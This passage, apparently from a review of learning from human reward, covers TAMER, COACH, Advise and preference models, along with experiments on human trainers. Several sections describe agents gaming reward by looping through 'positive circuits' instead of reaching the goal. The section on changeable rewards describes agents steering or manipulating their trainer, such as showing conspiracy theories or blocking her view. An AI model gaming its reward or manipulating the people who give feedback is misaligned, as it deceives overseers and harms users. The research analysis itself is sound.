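To prevent the loops, Knox and Stone change what happens at the goal. Suppose a trainer's presses amount to +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, the rule under which the robot looped for an average of about 0.25 per step. If docking returns the robot to its starting point and the run continues, it can earn 1 on every step by walking to the dock repeatedly, and no loop earns more. They call this kind of task *continuing* and remark that it can be seen as a trick played on the agent, since the person still cares only about reaching the goal.

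The difference between adding up praise and acting on it directly becomes sharper when the agent has a written reward as well. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, compared two ways of combining them. One adds the predicted human reward to the written reward at every step, so that both enter the return. The other leaves the written reward alone and adds the prediction only at the moment of choice, so that the agent picks the action with the highest

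Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the return it expects from the written reward. Mathematically, these are two settings of one dial. The first discounts human reward at the same rate as written reward, usually with γ at or near 1, and the second discounts it with γ = 0.

Knox and colleagues describe human reward as rich in information but flawed, and written reward as poor in information but flawless. They call written reward flawless because it defines which behaviour is optimal, so it can't be wrong about that. By this standard, even the rule that kept the robot stepping back and forth counts as flawless, so their description holds only where the written reward is valid.

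### Praise as evidence of what the teacher wants

Hadfield-Menell's robot treated a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. An agent can treat key presses in the same way. The Bayesian learner in Ho and colleagues' 2019 work assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind, and it tries to infer which one. After a history of feedback f₁, f₂ and so on,

P(π* | history) ∝ P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × … × P(π*).

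The learner then takes the action that is most probably correct, adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it.

A learner that treats feedback as evidence about which action is correct needs an assumption about how teachers respond to right and wrong actions. Ho and colleagues let feedback range from −1 to +1 and use an S-shaped curve that makes praise more likely after a correct action and punishment more likely after an incorrect one. With this curve, feedback of strength f multiplies the odds that the action was correct by e^(kf), where k measures how reliable the learner takes the teacher to be. Suppose k is 2 and a robot starts with even odds on whether forward or back is correct. Full-strength praise for a forward step raises the probability that forward is correct to 0.88, and a second round of praise raises it to 0.98. A third can add very little. Feedback of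 0 multiplies the odds by 1, so silence leaves them unchanged.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), reached a similar formula by counting labels. Their method, Advise, has a teacher say "right" or "wrong" after some of the agent's actions. They assume that she knows the right answer and that each label reaches the agent correctly with probability C. Suppose an action has received some approvals and some disapprovals. If it is right, each approval had probability C and each disapproval 1 − C, and if it is wrong, these are swapped. When the agent compares the two cases, matching approvals and disapprovals cancel, and only the difference Δ between their numbers remains:

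P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

For C = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

| Approvals minus disapprovals | C = 0.55 | C = 0.8 | C = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

If only one action in a state can be right, labels on the other actions also affect the probability that a given action is right. Griffith and colleagues make this probability proportional to C raised to the action's own Δ, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs. Suppose C is 0.8 and there are two actions, forward with two more approvals than disapprovals (Δ = 2) and back with one fewer (Δ = −1). The value for forward is 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 and the value for back is 0.8⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.05, so forward is right with probability 0.98.

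The agent is also learning from a written reward. Griffith and colleagues combine the two sources by multiplying their probabilities for each action and rescaling the products to sum to 1. If the robot's own experience gives forward a probability of 0.3 and the teacher's labels give it 0.94, the products are 0.282 for forward and 0.042 for back, and the combined probability of forward is 0.87. Multiplying is correct as long as the two sources' errors are independent.

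Unlike methods that turn "right" into a reward, this approach doesn't require anyone to choose a reward size, which the word itself doesn't specify. Griffith and colleagues tried sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the standard method, which adds feedback to the written reward. The best value was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger. Advise needs only C, a meaningful quantity that one can estimate.

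But a single fixed C can also mislead. If C is 0.8, an action with two approvals and no disapprovals gets a probability of 0.94, and so does an action with 102 approvals and 100 disapprovals, because the formula uses only the difference between the two counts. A teacher who was right 80% of the time would have given about 162 of those 202 labels the same way, so the nearly even split suggests that she is guessing. The formula also treats every error as random noise. If a teacher mistakenly believes that the long way round is correct, five approvals make the agent 99.9% sure that it is, and more approvals make it even surer.

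Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher that made exactly the random errors the formula assumes. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers added a penalty of 10 to all but one, so that only one would be right, as Advise assumes. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions are true, but not whether people fit them.

A further assumption is that the right action stays the same throughout training. Suppose the robot starts by crossing the grass, and its teacher approves ten times when it takes a detour along the path. Later it finds a direct path, and she disapproves of the detour five times. Approvals of the detour still outnumber disapprovals by five, so with C at 0.8 the robot still assigns a 99.9% probability to her wanting the detour.

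### Praise relative to current behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced an algorithm for teachers like this one. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, reads feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the return from following the current policy from s onward. Suppose the teacher values crossing the grass at 0, the detour at 0.6 and the direct path at 1. The advantage of each route depends on the robot's current policy.

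| Robot's usual route | Advantage of grass | Advantage of detour | Advantage of direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Detour | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Direct path | −1 | −0.4 | 0 |

A teacher who responded according to this table would praise the detour at first and punish it later, without having changed her mind. She would also give stronger feedback for larger improvements and stop praising the direct path once the robot always took it.

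COACH puts the feedback straight into a policy-gradient update, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ in whichever direction makes a praised action more likely:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

In this formula, f is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions more weight, because the teacher has few chances to judge them. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, a second component called the critic learns to estimate the advantage. COACH has no critic because the teacher's feedback replaces that estimate.

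For example, a robot might step forward with probability σ(θ), which rises with θ, and otherwise step back. It starts at θ = 0, so both directions are equally likely. With a learning rate of α = 1, if the teacher presses +1 after a forward step, the probability of stepping forward rises to 0.62. A second such press raises it to 0.71. When she stops pressing, the policy stops changing, which is right if she stopped because the robot had nothing left to improve.

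If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This also holds if the teacher adds any amount that is the same for every action in a state. A teacher who gives every action an extra point therefore does no harm on average, though she makes learning noisier. But if an agent adds up its rewards, an extra point per step can be enough to keep it from ever finishing the task.

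The same fact protects COACH from some misjudgements, because errors that are consistent across actions cancel out. Suppose the robot crosses the grass nine times in ten and takes the detour once, but its teacher thinks it has already mastered the direct path. She gives −1 for grass and −0.4 for the detour. The average is −0.94, so the detour is well above average and the robot still shifts towards it. But selective silence does not cancel out. If the teacher looks away whenever the robot crosses the grass and punishes only the detour, grass gets 0 and the detour gets −0.4, so the robot moves back to the grass.

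The real-time version of COACH also has to account for the trainer's reaction time. On a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, a reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds means the trainer's button press arrives 6 to 24 decisions late. The algorithm assigns each press to the action a fixed number of steps earlier and spreads some of its effect over the actions before that, with less for older ones. The trainer can choose how far back the effect reaches.

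### Choosing between two behaviours

The usual formula for turning people's choices between two behaviours into a reward model is called the Bradley-Terry model. When the behaviours are clips of several steps, it compares S_A, the sum of the scores of all the steps in clip A, with S_B, the same sum for clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(S_A − S_B).

To fit a reward model, a computer starts with arbitrary scores, calculates the probability they give to each choice people made, and adjusts the scores to raise those probabilities. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 affects the difference between the two options' scores about four times as much as one to which it gave a probability of 0.88.

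The model infers how much better one option is from how consistently people choose it. If 60% of people prefer answer A, its fitted lead is about 0.4, whether everyone is mildly unsure or two camps hold strong and opposite views. If everyone prefers A because of a misplaced comma in B, no finite lead fits the data perfectly, so the lead keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. A trivial but obvious flaw can therefore lower the fitted reward more than a serious one that people disagree about.

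The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the reward it contains. Under the valid rule for the docking robot, −1 for every step, a three-step clip of the robot walking towards the dock and a three-step clip of it walking away both score −3, provided neither reaches the dock. The model then predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but almost anyone would choose the first, because they can see where the robot is heading. The fitted scores will therefore reflect progress, with forward steps scoring higher than backward ones, so they will rate the robot's actions rather than define its goal.

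Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal the differences between scores but not their zero point, which causes trouble when an agent adds the scores up. If people prefer a forward step to a backward one 88% of the time, the forward step scores 2 points more. Scores of +2 and 0, +1 and −1, or 0 and −2 fit these choices equally well. With γ = 1 and no other reward for docking, a robot using the first pair gains 2 points from every trip back and forth, so it never docks. A round trip earns nothing with the second pair and loses 2 points with the third.

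When a language model gives one answer to one prompt, leaving the reward's zero point undefined is harmless, because adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change their ranking. It becomes a problem when the agent can decide how long a run lasts.

### When the agent can change the teacher

All these methods try to infer what a person's feedback means, and most assume that what she wants stays the same. But an agent that learns while she rewards it may also change what she wants. If its objective counts her later rewards, it may get more reward by changing her standards than by meeting them.

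In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this by giving the person a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later showing at +100.

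Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, based on what he wants at that step, and doing nothing scores 0. Over two steps, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Over three steps it scores 100, and every further step adds another 100. If the steps continue forever and later ratings are discounted by a factor γ per step, showing him the theories scores higher than doing nothing whenever γ is above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, because they add up clicks, and users click on what they want at that moment. Live human reward has the same structure when an agent tries to maximise it.

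Carroll and colleagues show that one apparent remedy, fitting a reward model once and then freezing it, brings problems of its own. If the designers fitted the model after Bob's conversion, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie likes while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this *reward lock-in*.

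Their examples are small constructions, and the results depend on the numbers. If the converted Bob rated each showing at 10, the system would need 10 more showings to make up for the first. Whether the influence seems objectionable also depends on the story. The same mathematics could describe a student who hates practising an instrument until practice makes him love it, and few people would object to that. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure may not reveal which influence is acceptable. They compared eight objectives for an agent whose user's preferences can change, and every one either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

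The strength of an agent's incentive to steer its trainer depends on how it interprets her feedback. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to go to one of two docks, and the robot initially considers each equally likely. It can always reach the near dock but reaches the far one only half the time, and success is worth 1. If the robot lets the trainer choose freely, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it blocks her view of the far dock, she is certain to choose the near one. A robot that defines success as reaching whichever dock she chooses then has an expected reward of 1, so it gains by blocking her view.

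A robot that takes her choice as evidence of what she wanted all along gains nothing by interfering. It knows that she would have chosen the near dock in any case, so it learns nothing from her answer and the odds stay even. Its best plan is then the near dock, with an expected value of 0.5, which is 0.25 less than if it had not interfered. This protection works only if the robot accurately models how its behaviour affects her answers. If it overlooks that it was blocking her view, it will take her answer at face value. There must also be something she wanted all along, which Bob's case puts in doubt.

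TAMER offers a different kind of protection. With γ = 0, it would never accept Bob's −100 for the sake of later gains. But a short horizon doesn't rule out all influence. Carroll and colleagues warn that shortening it can create other incentives. An agent that maximizes only the reward from the next press can still benefit from misleading the trainer in ways that please her immediately. Its model of her will also change as her standards change, whether or not the agent caused them to.

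### The teacher's judgement as a ceiling

An agent that learns from a person's approval might never surpass that person's judgement. A TAMER agent with a perfect model of its trainer takes whichever action she rates highest in each state. If she rates another action above the best one, the agent avoids the best action, and further training only makes it do so more reliably. Knox and Stone expected the trainer's information to limit the performance of their TAMER agents.

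Suppose a side door leads to the dock in two steps, but the trainer thinks it opens into a cupboard. She punishes the robot for turning towards it, and the robot learns to keep away. A robot trained on the programmer's original rule, +1 for docking, may go through the door by accident, reach the dock early and learn to go that way every time, even if the programmer didn't know about the door.

An agent can still learn to outperform its trainer, because its limit depends on what she can recognise, which may be well beyond what she can do. Knox and Stone give the example of people who can judge a simulated helicopter's flight but can't control it. Random mistakes don't set a limit either. If a teacher labels an action correctly 60% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of 25 labels will be correct about 85% of the time. An agent that pools her labels can therefore be more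 reliable than she is on any one occasion. Pooling doesn't remove errors that she makes every time, like the one about the door.

Her choice of what to judge matters more than either of these. If she rewards single steps, she teaches the robot her own idea of the route. If she rewards only arrival, the robot learns the goal and can find the side door, just as it would under the programmer's rule. This is the advantage that Knox and Stone saw in high discount factors. The ceiling therefore comes from judging actions before their results are known, which a person giving live reward doesn't have to do. Written rewards can have a ceiling for the same reason, as when a chess program is rewarded for captures and so learns its designer's opinion of how to win.

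If the teacher rewards only the result, the robot again wanders until it happens to reach the dock, and she has to sit and watch. The agent must count future reward to connect her one press with the steps that led to it. If she also gives any praise along the way, such an agent is exposed to positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn net reward each time it repeats them. Counting future reward also gives the agent a reason to influence her. A discount factor of 0 protects against both problems, but it ties the agent to her opinion of each step.

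## Experiments with people who reward an agent as it learns

An agent that maximizes its total reward will go round in circles if its trainer rewards steps forward more than she punishes steps back. Formal analysis can't show how often trainers do this, so researchers have studied it by recording every signal people give while training an agent.

### More praise than punishment

In *Teachable robots* (2008), Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a simulated kitchen. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 teachers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent generally performed worst. Over whole sessions, 69.8% of signals were positive. Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people used rewards to guide what the agent would do next, as well as to judge what it had just done. For example, if the docking robot has just stepped back and its trainer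 presses the reward key to urge it forward, an algorithm that credits each press to recent steps will credit the step back.

Knox and Stone looked for the same surplus of praise in records from their earlier work, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance doesn't explain the surplus, because the trainers of eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines in a game still gave more reward than punishment. Many of those eight agents averaged less than one line per game.

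The Tetris and car agents were myopic, so a general surplus of praise did them little harm.

### Agents that add up the praise

Knox and Stone tested what a more far-sighted agent would do with the same human rewards, using the fixed reward functions they had fitted to logs from the 19 people who had trained the car. In this task, the car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone trained new agents on each function at 15 discount factors, for 4,000 runs each, and cut off any run that lasted 400 steps.

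With a discount factor of γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 runs under any of the 19 reward functions, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same happened under 18 of the 19. The agents at γ = 1 often drove well early in training before their performance collapsed. The researchers watched five of these agents and saw each one repeating a circuit.

These agents had learned to collect reward. As the discount factor rose, they collected more of it even though their driving got worse. With all 19 functions, the agent collected more predicted human reward per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

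Because those 19 people had been responding to a myopic agent, Knox and Stone also ran a live experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants taught a simulated frog robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each participant first steered the robot to the water three times and practised training it. The researchers promised 25% more pay to the trainers of the better half of the robots.

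The researchers recruited 50 people and randomly assigned each a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps, which took about four minutes. After the researchers excluded people who had barely pressed the keys and those with faulty records, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 in each group.

Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times far more often than robots with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006; a gap this large would be very unlikely if γ made no difference). The gap between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was also statistically significant, but the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not. Those last two groups had only 18 trainers in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

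Within each group, the robots that never reached the water were the ones whose trainers gave the most praise relative to punishment. The more far-sighted the robot (the higher its γ), the lower the ratio of praise to punishment above which it failed.

Because the maze was small, the researchers could check every fitted reward function for loops with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 functions (83%), including functions from people who trained myopic robots, for which the loops were harmless. Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half created a loop. All seven trainers who avoided loops gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

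All ten trainers of myopic robots gave more reward than punishment, while most of those whose robots had γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

Since the researchers assigned discount factors at random, the robots' behaviour probably caused this shift. Trainers may have noticed that praise wasn't working and changed their method. Or they may have kept the same habits and punished more often because a robot that goes in circles makes more mistakes. Totals of reward and punishment are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

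Knox and Stone rejected the idea that, if punishment works better, trainers should give nothing else. A robot that only loses points has a reason to finish quickly, but training it this way assumes that every way of finishing is a success. If the maze also contained a pit that ended the run, the robot would do best to reach the goal or the pit, whichever was nearer, and the trainer would have no way to tell it which ending she wanted.

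### Letting the task continue after the goal

Knox and Stone instead tried the continuing version of the task, in which the robot returns to the start after reaching the water, so success no longer prevents it from receiving more praise.

Suppose a generous trainer adds 0.5 to the reward for every step, right or wrong, and γ is 0.99. If the run ends at the water, this bonus adds about 8.7 to the return of the 19-step route and 50 to the return of wandering forever. If the task continues after the agent reaches the water, the bonus adds 50 to both, so it doesn't affect which is better.

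The researchers repeated the live experiment with this change, and 107 trainers remained after exclusions. This time the robots with γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and the 0.99 group had the highest share of complete successes. Fewer robots succeeded at γ = 1. The researchers had expected this because an undiscounted sum over a task that never ends doesn't distinguish well between policies. In the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, more praise was now associated with more success. Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 group as the first known case of an agent with a long horizon learning successfully from live human reward.

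To test whether a long horizon has any advantage when a myopic robot does about as well, the researchers took the robots that had reached the water five times within 300 steps and changed their situation. They first started each robot from ten cells off the best route. Of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. Robots with lower discount factors generally did so less often.

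They then blocked the best route two cells short of the water.

| Discount factor | Successfully trained robots that found another way |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

These results fit the idea that a far-sighted robot can learn both the goal and a route to it from its trainer. This was far from certain, because some trainers said they had only rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, and such feedback need not contain any information about the goal.

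The second test, with the blocked route, gives better evidence than the first, in which robots with different discount factors may have visited the ten cells more or less often during training, which would affect how well they did there. But ten of the 19 robots failed the second test. The robots also all had a complete map of which moves led where, which robots outside the laboratory rarely have.

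### Larger tasks bring the problem back

The robots in these experiments constantly updated their estimate of every cell's value. No agent can do that in a task with millions of states, so most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone gave some trainers a robot that planned locally, by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from its current position. Both kinds of robot had γ = 0.99 and did the continuing task. The robots that updated every cell first reached the water after a median of 70 steps, and the robots that planned locally after a median of 250.

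The researchers suspect that the surplus of praise was again responsible. A new robot starts with a value of 0 for every cell. Praise raises the values of the cells the robot visits and those nearby, so familiar places have higher values than unexplored ones and the robot stays among them. The trainer then has no chance to reward it near the water, so those cells keep a value of 0. The researchers mapped the values that a local planner had learned and found that many distant cells had never been updated.

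Starting with high values for unexplored cells would draw the robot outwards. But it would spend a long time doing things its trainer had already punished, and she might conclude that it couldn't learn.

With the local planner, the continuing version of the task did not clearly improve overall success, but it may have made learning more stable. Among robots that had completed a run by the shortest route, 4 of 11 later went back to worse routes in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 when runs ended at the water. These numbers are too small to be sure of the difference. For the simulated car, whose algorithm also favours nearby states, the continuing version improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, though performance was still poor above 0.9.

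In a final experiment with 59 trainers, the researchers added a pit that was closer to the start than the water. The thorough planner again did best when the task continued, but it succeeded less often than the local planner when runs ended at the water or the pit. Knox and Stone suggest that the local planner was too weak to find some of the loops in its trainer's rewards. A better planner can therefore do worse at the task if its objective is wrong.

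They recommend myopic learning for practical use and leave long horizons to further research. They also warn that a different interface, different instructions or different values for the keys might have given qualitatively different results.

### Loops without a surplus of praise

Knox and Stone attribute positive circuits to people's generosity. Ho and colleagues found that people create them even when they use reward and punishment equally.

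Their participants taught virtual dogs in a yard of nine tiles. A path led from the bottom left corner up to the top and across to the house in the top right, and a garden filled the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 40 people each watched 24 separate dogs take a single step, which covered every possible move in the yard. After each step, they responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between. The average setting was −0.03, almost exactly neutral.

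Of the 39 participants with usable data, 36 created at least one positive circuit. To avoid assuming that a scolding and a word of praise cancel out, the researchers asked each participant questions such as whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing at all, and 25 thought it would. The researchers counted a loop through the garden as a positive circuit only if the participant's own answers implied that the praise would outweigh the scolding for the dog.

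The longest loop runs up the path, one tile to the right, down through the garden and back to the start. Its six steps together earned +1.20 on average. At γ = 0.99, a dog that kept walking this loop would earn a return of about 20, while the four steps home could earn at most 4.

Using reward and punishment equally doesn't prevent this, because the dog chooses which steps to repeat. It can keep taking the highly rewarded ones and avoid most of the punished ones, however severe the punishment.

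Ho and colleagues found two main teaching styles. Fifteen participants judged whether each step was correct, so they punished a dog for entering the garden or turning back and praised it for leaving the garden or moving towards the house. Sixteen others judged the dog's location after each step. They praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking up and down the path. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Most of the 16 who judged by location had understood the task, since 11 of them had mentioned the house when they described it in their own words beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest.

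The balanced feedback from Ho's participants seems to contradict the surplus of praise that Knox and Stone found. This may be partly because Ho's participants judged every possible move once, including all the bad ones, while a trainer who works with a learning agent sees more and more good moves. Someone with the same habits could give balanced feedback in one experiment and mostly praise in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trainers of the failing Tetris agents were generous too.

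Another possible objection is that the slider mixed direct rewards, such as a biscuit, with messages, such as praise, and people might use the two differently. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half had a scale with only physical treatment (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half had one with only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. On the physical scale, 36 of 40 people created a positive circuit, and on the verbal scale 35 of 40 did, so people evidently used both kinds of signal in the same way.

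In these experiments no single dog took more than one step, so participants never saw a dog exploit a loop. Ho and colleagues next had people train one dog over several simulated days. Unknown to the participants, the dog followed a script in which it improved no matter what they did, and on one of the last days it walked the six-step loop. In the first version, 37 participants gave the loop an average of +0.67 after the dog had performed perfectly for two days. In a longer version, 41 participants gave it an average of +0.19 after seven perfect days, which was not distinguishable from zero.

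People therefore reduce their praise only slowly after a learner has mastered a task. After the seven perfect days, participants still gave an average of about 0.43 for each correct step on the way to the house. They had noticed the dog's progress, because their ratings of its ability followed its actual ability almost exactly. A learner that maximised reward would have had many days to exploit the loop before the praise faded.

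### Teaching a learner that really maximises reward

A teacher might stop giving too much reward for intermediate steps once she saw a dog exploit it. Ho and colleagues tested this in three more experiments, with 180 participants each. Every participant taught one of six learning programs for ten simulated days of up to ten steps each. Two of the programs treated feedback as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted, while the other four maximised reward.

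All six programs had already learned the task from simulated teachers. One teaching scheme that worked for every program punished the learner for entering the garden or turning back, and rewarded it only for reaching the house from the path.

Few people found such a scheme. By the last four days, participants had taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the two evidence-based learners into the house. The others tended to stay on the path and collect praise.

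People generally had more trouble teaching the more capable reward maximisers. Programs that planned ahead with a map of the yard learned the task less often than programs that relied on trial and error. The trial-and-error programs did better partly because they sometimes settled on going home without finding that a loop earned more reward.

In the first experiment, every program made some random moves, which might have hidden what it was doing. The pattern held when the researchers removed the random moves, and also when they replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

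Ho and colleagues then compared the rewards people gave each kind of learner for the same correct steps along the path. Teachers did not cut these rewards faster for the reward maximisers, as they should have if they had recognised the exploitation. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the rewards.

This comparison helps explain why Knox and Stone's trainers shifted towards punishment. A teacher punishes more in total when a learner makes more mistakes, but she changes her reward for a particular correct step only if her standards change. Ho's participants didn't lower that reward for learners that exploited them, so at least some of the shift in Knox and Stone's study probably came from far-sighted robots making more mistakes.

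Some people do seem to adapt. Even when γ was 0.99 or 1, a few of Knox and Stone's trainers got the robot to the water, and they used much more punishment than successful trainers of myopic robots. Knox and Stone's trainers had up to 300 steps with one robot, compared with no more than 100 in Ho's experiments. With more practice, or an explanation of how the learner used their rewards, Ho's participants might have changed their method too.

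Experts can make the same mistake, as Randløv and Alstrøm did with the simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

### Standards that depend on the agent's past behaviour

Praise declined over Ho's longer experiment, which suggests that people judge a step by comparing it with what the learner usually does. But participants might have grown tired. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a test that rules out tiredness by comparing people at the same stage of training.

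Participants on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each level looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but went further than it needed to, and a good dog took the shortest route round them.

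Each participant watched three runs and gave feedback from −50 to 50 after every step. The dog followed a script and always took the alright route in the third run. The groups differed only in what they had seen in the first two runs, and the researchers compared their feedback for the first step of the third run.

| First two runs | Third run | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
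| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. Because the step was identical, a fixed reward function that depends only on the dog's position and action can't describe the feedback from all three groups. An algorithm that assumes such a function will treat the difference as noise.

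The result supports the idea behind COACH, which treats feedback as an action's advantage over the agent's current behaviour, but it doesn't fit the formula well. If people reported the advantage exactly, a dog that stayed alright would receive about 0, because it was doing as well as usual, and a dog that had declined from good to alright would receive negative feedback. Instead, people clearly punished the steady dog, and they punished the declining dog slightly less, although this difference was not statistically significant.

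Only the improving group differed reliably from the other two. A simpler description would be that people punish a flawed step unless it clearly improves on what came before. People in the improving group also disagreed with one another, with a standard deviation of 22 points around a mean of less than 10, so many of them must have punished the step. The experiment covers one step of one short task, and what the researchers told people about the dog's earlier training may have affected their expectations as much as what they watched did.

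The same habit makes recordings of human reward harder to reuse. A reward function fitted to a recording mixes judgements the trainer made when the agent performed very badly with judgements she made when it was nearly perfect. The 19 car reward functions from Knox and Stone's experiment have this weakness.

### Teachers who misunderstand the environment

A trainer who is wrong about how the agent's world works, for example by thinking that a side door opens into a cupboard when it doesn't, can give the wrong rewards. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*.

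All participants helped a cartoon elf plan a walk across a map full of holes to reach a cookie. Half saw maps of dry grass and half saw ice and snow. The researchers then told some in each group that the ground was firm and the edges of the holes were safe, and told the others that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the holes. They worded both messages as facts about the ground, without recommending a route.

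The participants gave feedback on planned routes and never rewarded a learning agent. The three kinds of feedback were choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made the elf stop and plan again. For each map, the researchers had computed the best route on firm ground and the best route on slippery ground, where the elf had a one-in-three chance of slipping on a tile next to a hole. They scored each person's feedback by which of the two routes it was closer to.

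The message about the ground shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation. To measure how much of this shift came from a change in beliefs, Shaheen and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. In the grass group, the effect mediated by this rating was 0.59 standard deviations, a little over half of the total. In the ice group, it was 0.33, about a third. They found no evidence that the effect depended on which of the three kinds of feedback people gave.

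Changes in the rating didn't explain the rest of the effect. Some participants may have taken the message as a hint about what the researchers wanted, despite its careful wording. A single question on a five-point scale may also have missed part of what people believed. Either way, the estimate of the message's overall effect is reliable because the researchers assigned the message at random, but the share they attribute to beliefs depends on their statistical model.

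An algorithm that assumes the teacher's beliefs about the ground are correct will misinterpret such feedback. If she steers the elf away from a safe edge because she thinks it is slippery, the algorithm may infer that she likes long routes. It could then choose long routes on a different map where nothing is dangerous. Asking her for corrections instead of comparisons wouldn't help, since her mistaken belief affects both.

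Nearly all the participants were students or staff at one American university. The researchers also made the two messages as different as they could, so ordinary misunderstandings may be milder and have smaller effects. The elf never took its planned walks, so nobody could find out that they were wrong.

A person who trains a live agent can sometimes learn from what it does. If the docking robot walks along an edge several times without slipping, its trainer may stop punishing it for going there. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious trainer may never let the agent try, and so never see that the edge is safe.

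## Studies of people who write reward functions

Unlike a human trainer, who may have only a moment to judge each step and press one of two keys, a programmer who writes a reward function has time to work out what it encourages before any agent learns from it. Studies suggest that few designers do this. Most write a first version, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and change the numbers.

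### How designers arrive at their numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American research universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their most recent one by trial and error. For the first draft, 15 drew on intuition about how the agent would learn, and 15 borrowed a reward function that someone else had written. Only 10 specified a performance objective for the task. (They could choose several answers.)

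To judge a draft reward function, 18 participants watched the trained agent and 15 plotted some measure of performance, but only six plotted the return from the reward function they were changing. Without that plot, a designer can't easily tell whether the reward function is bad or the agent is failing to maximize it. When performance stalled, 13 changed the reward function and 11 changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Seven changed the reward function because the agent had found a loophole in it.

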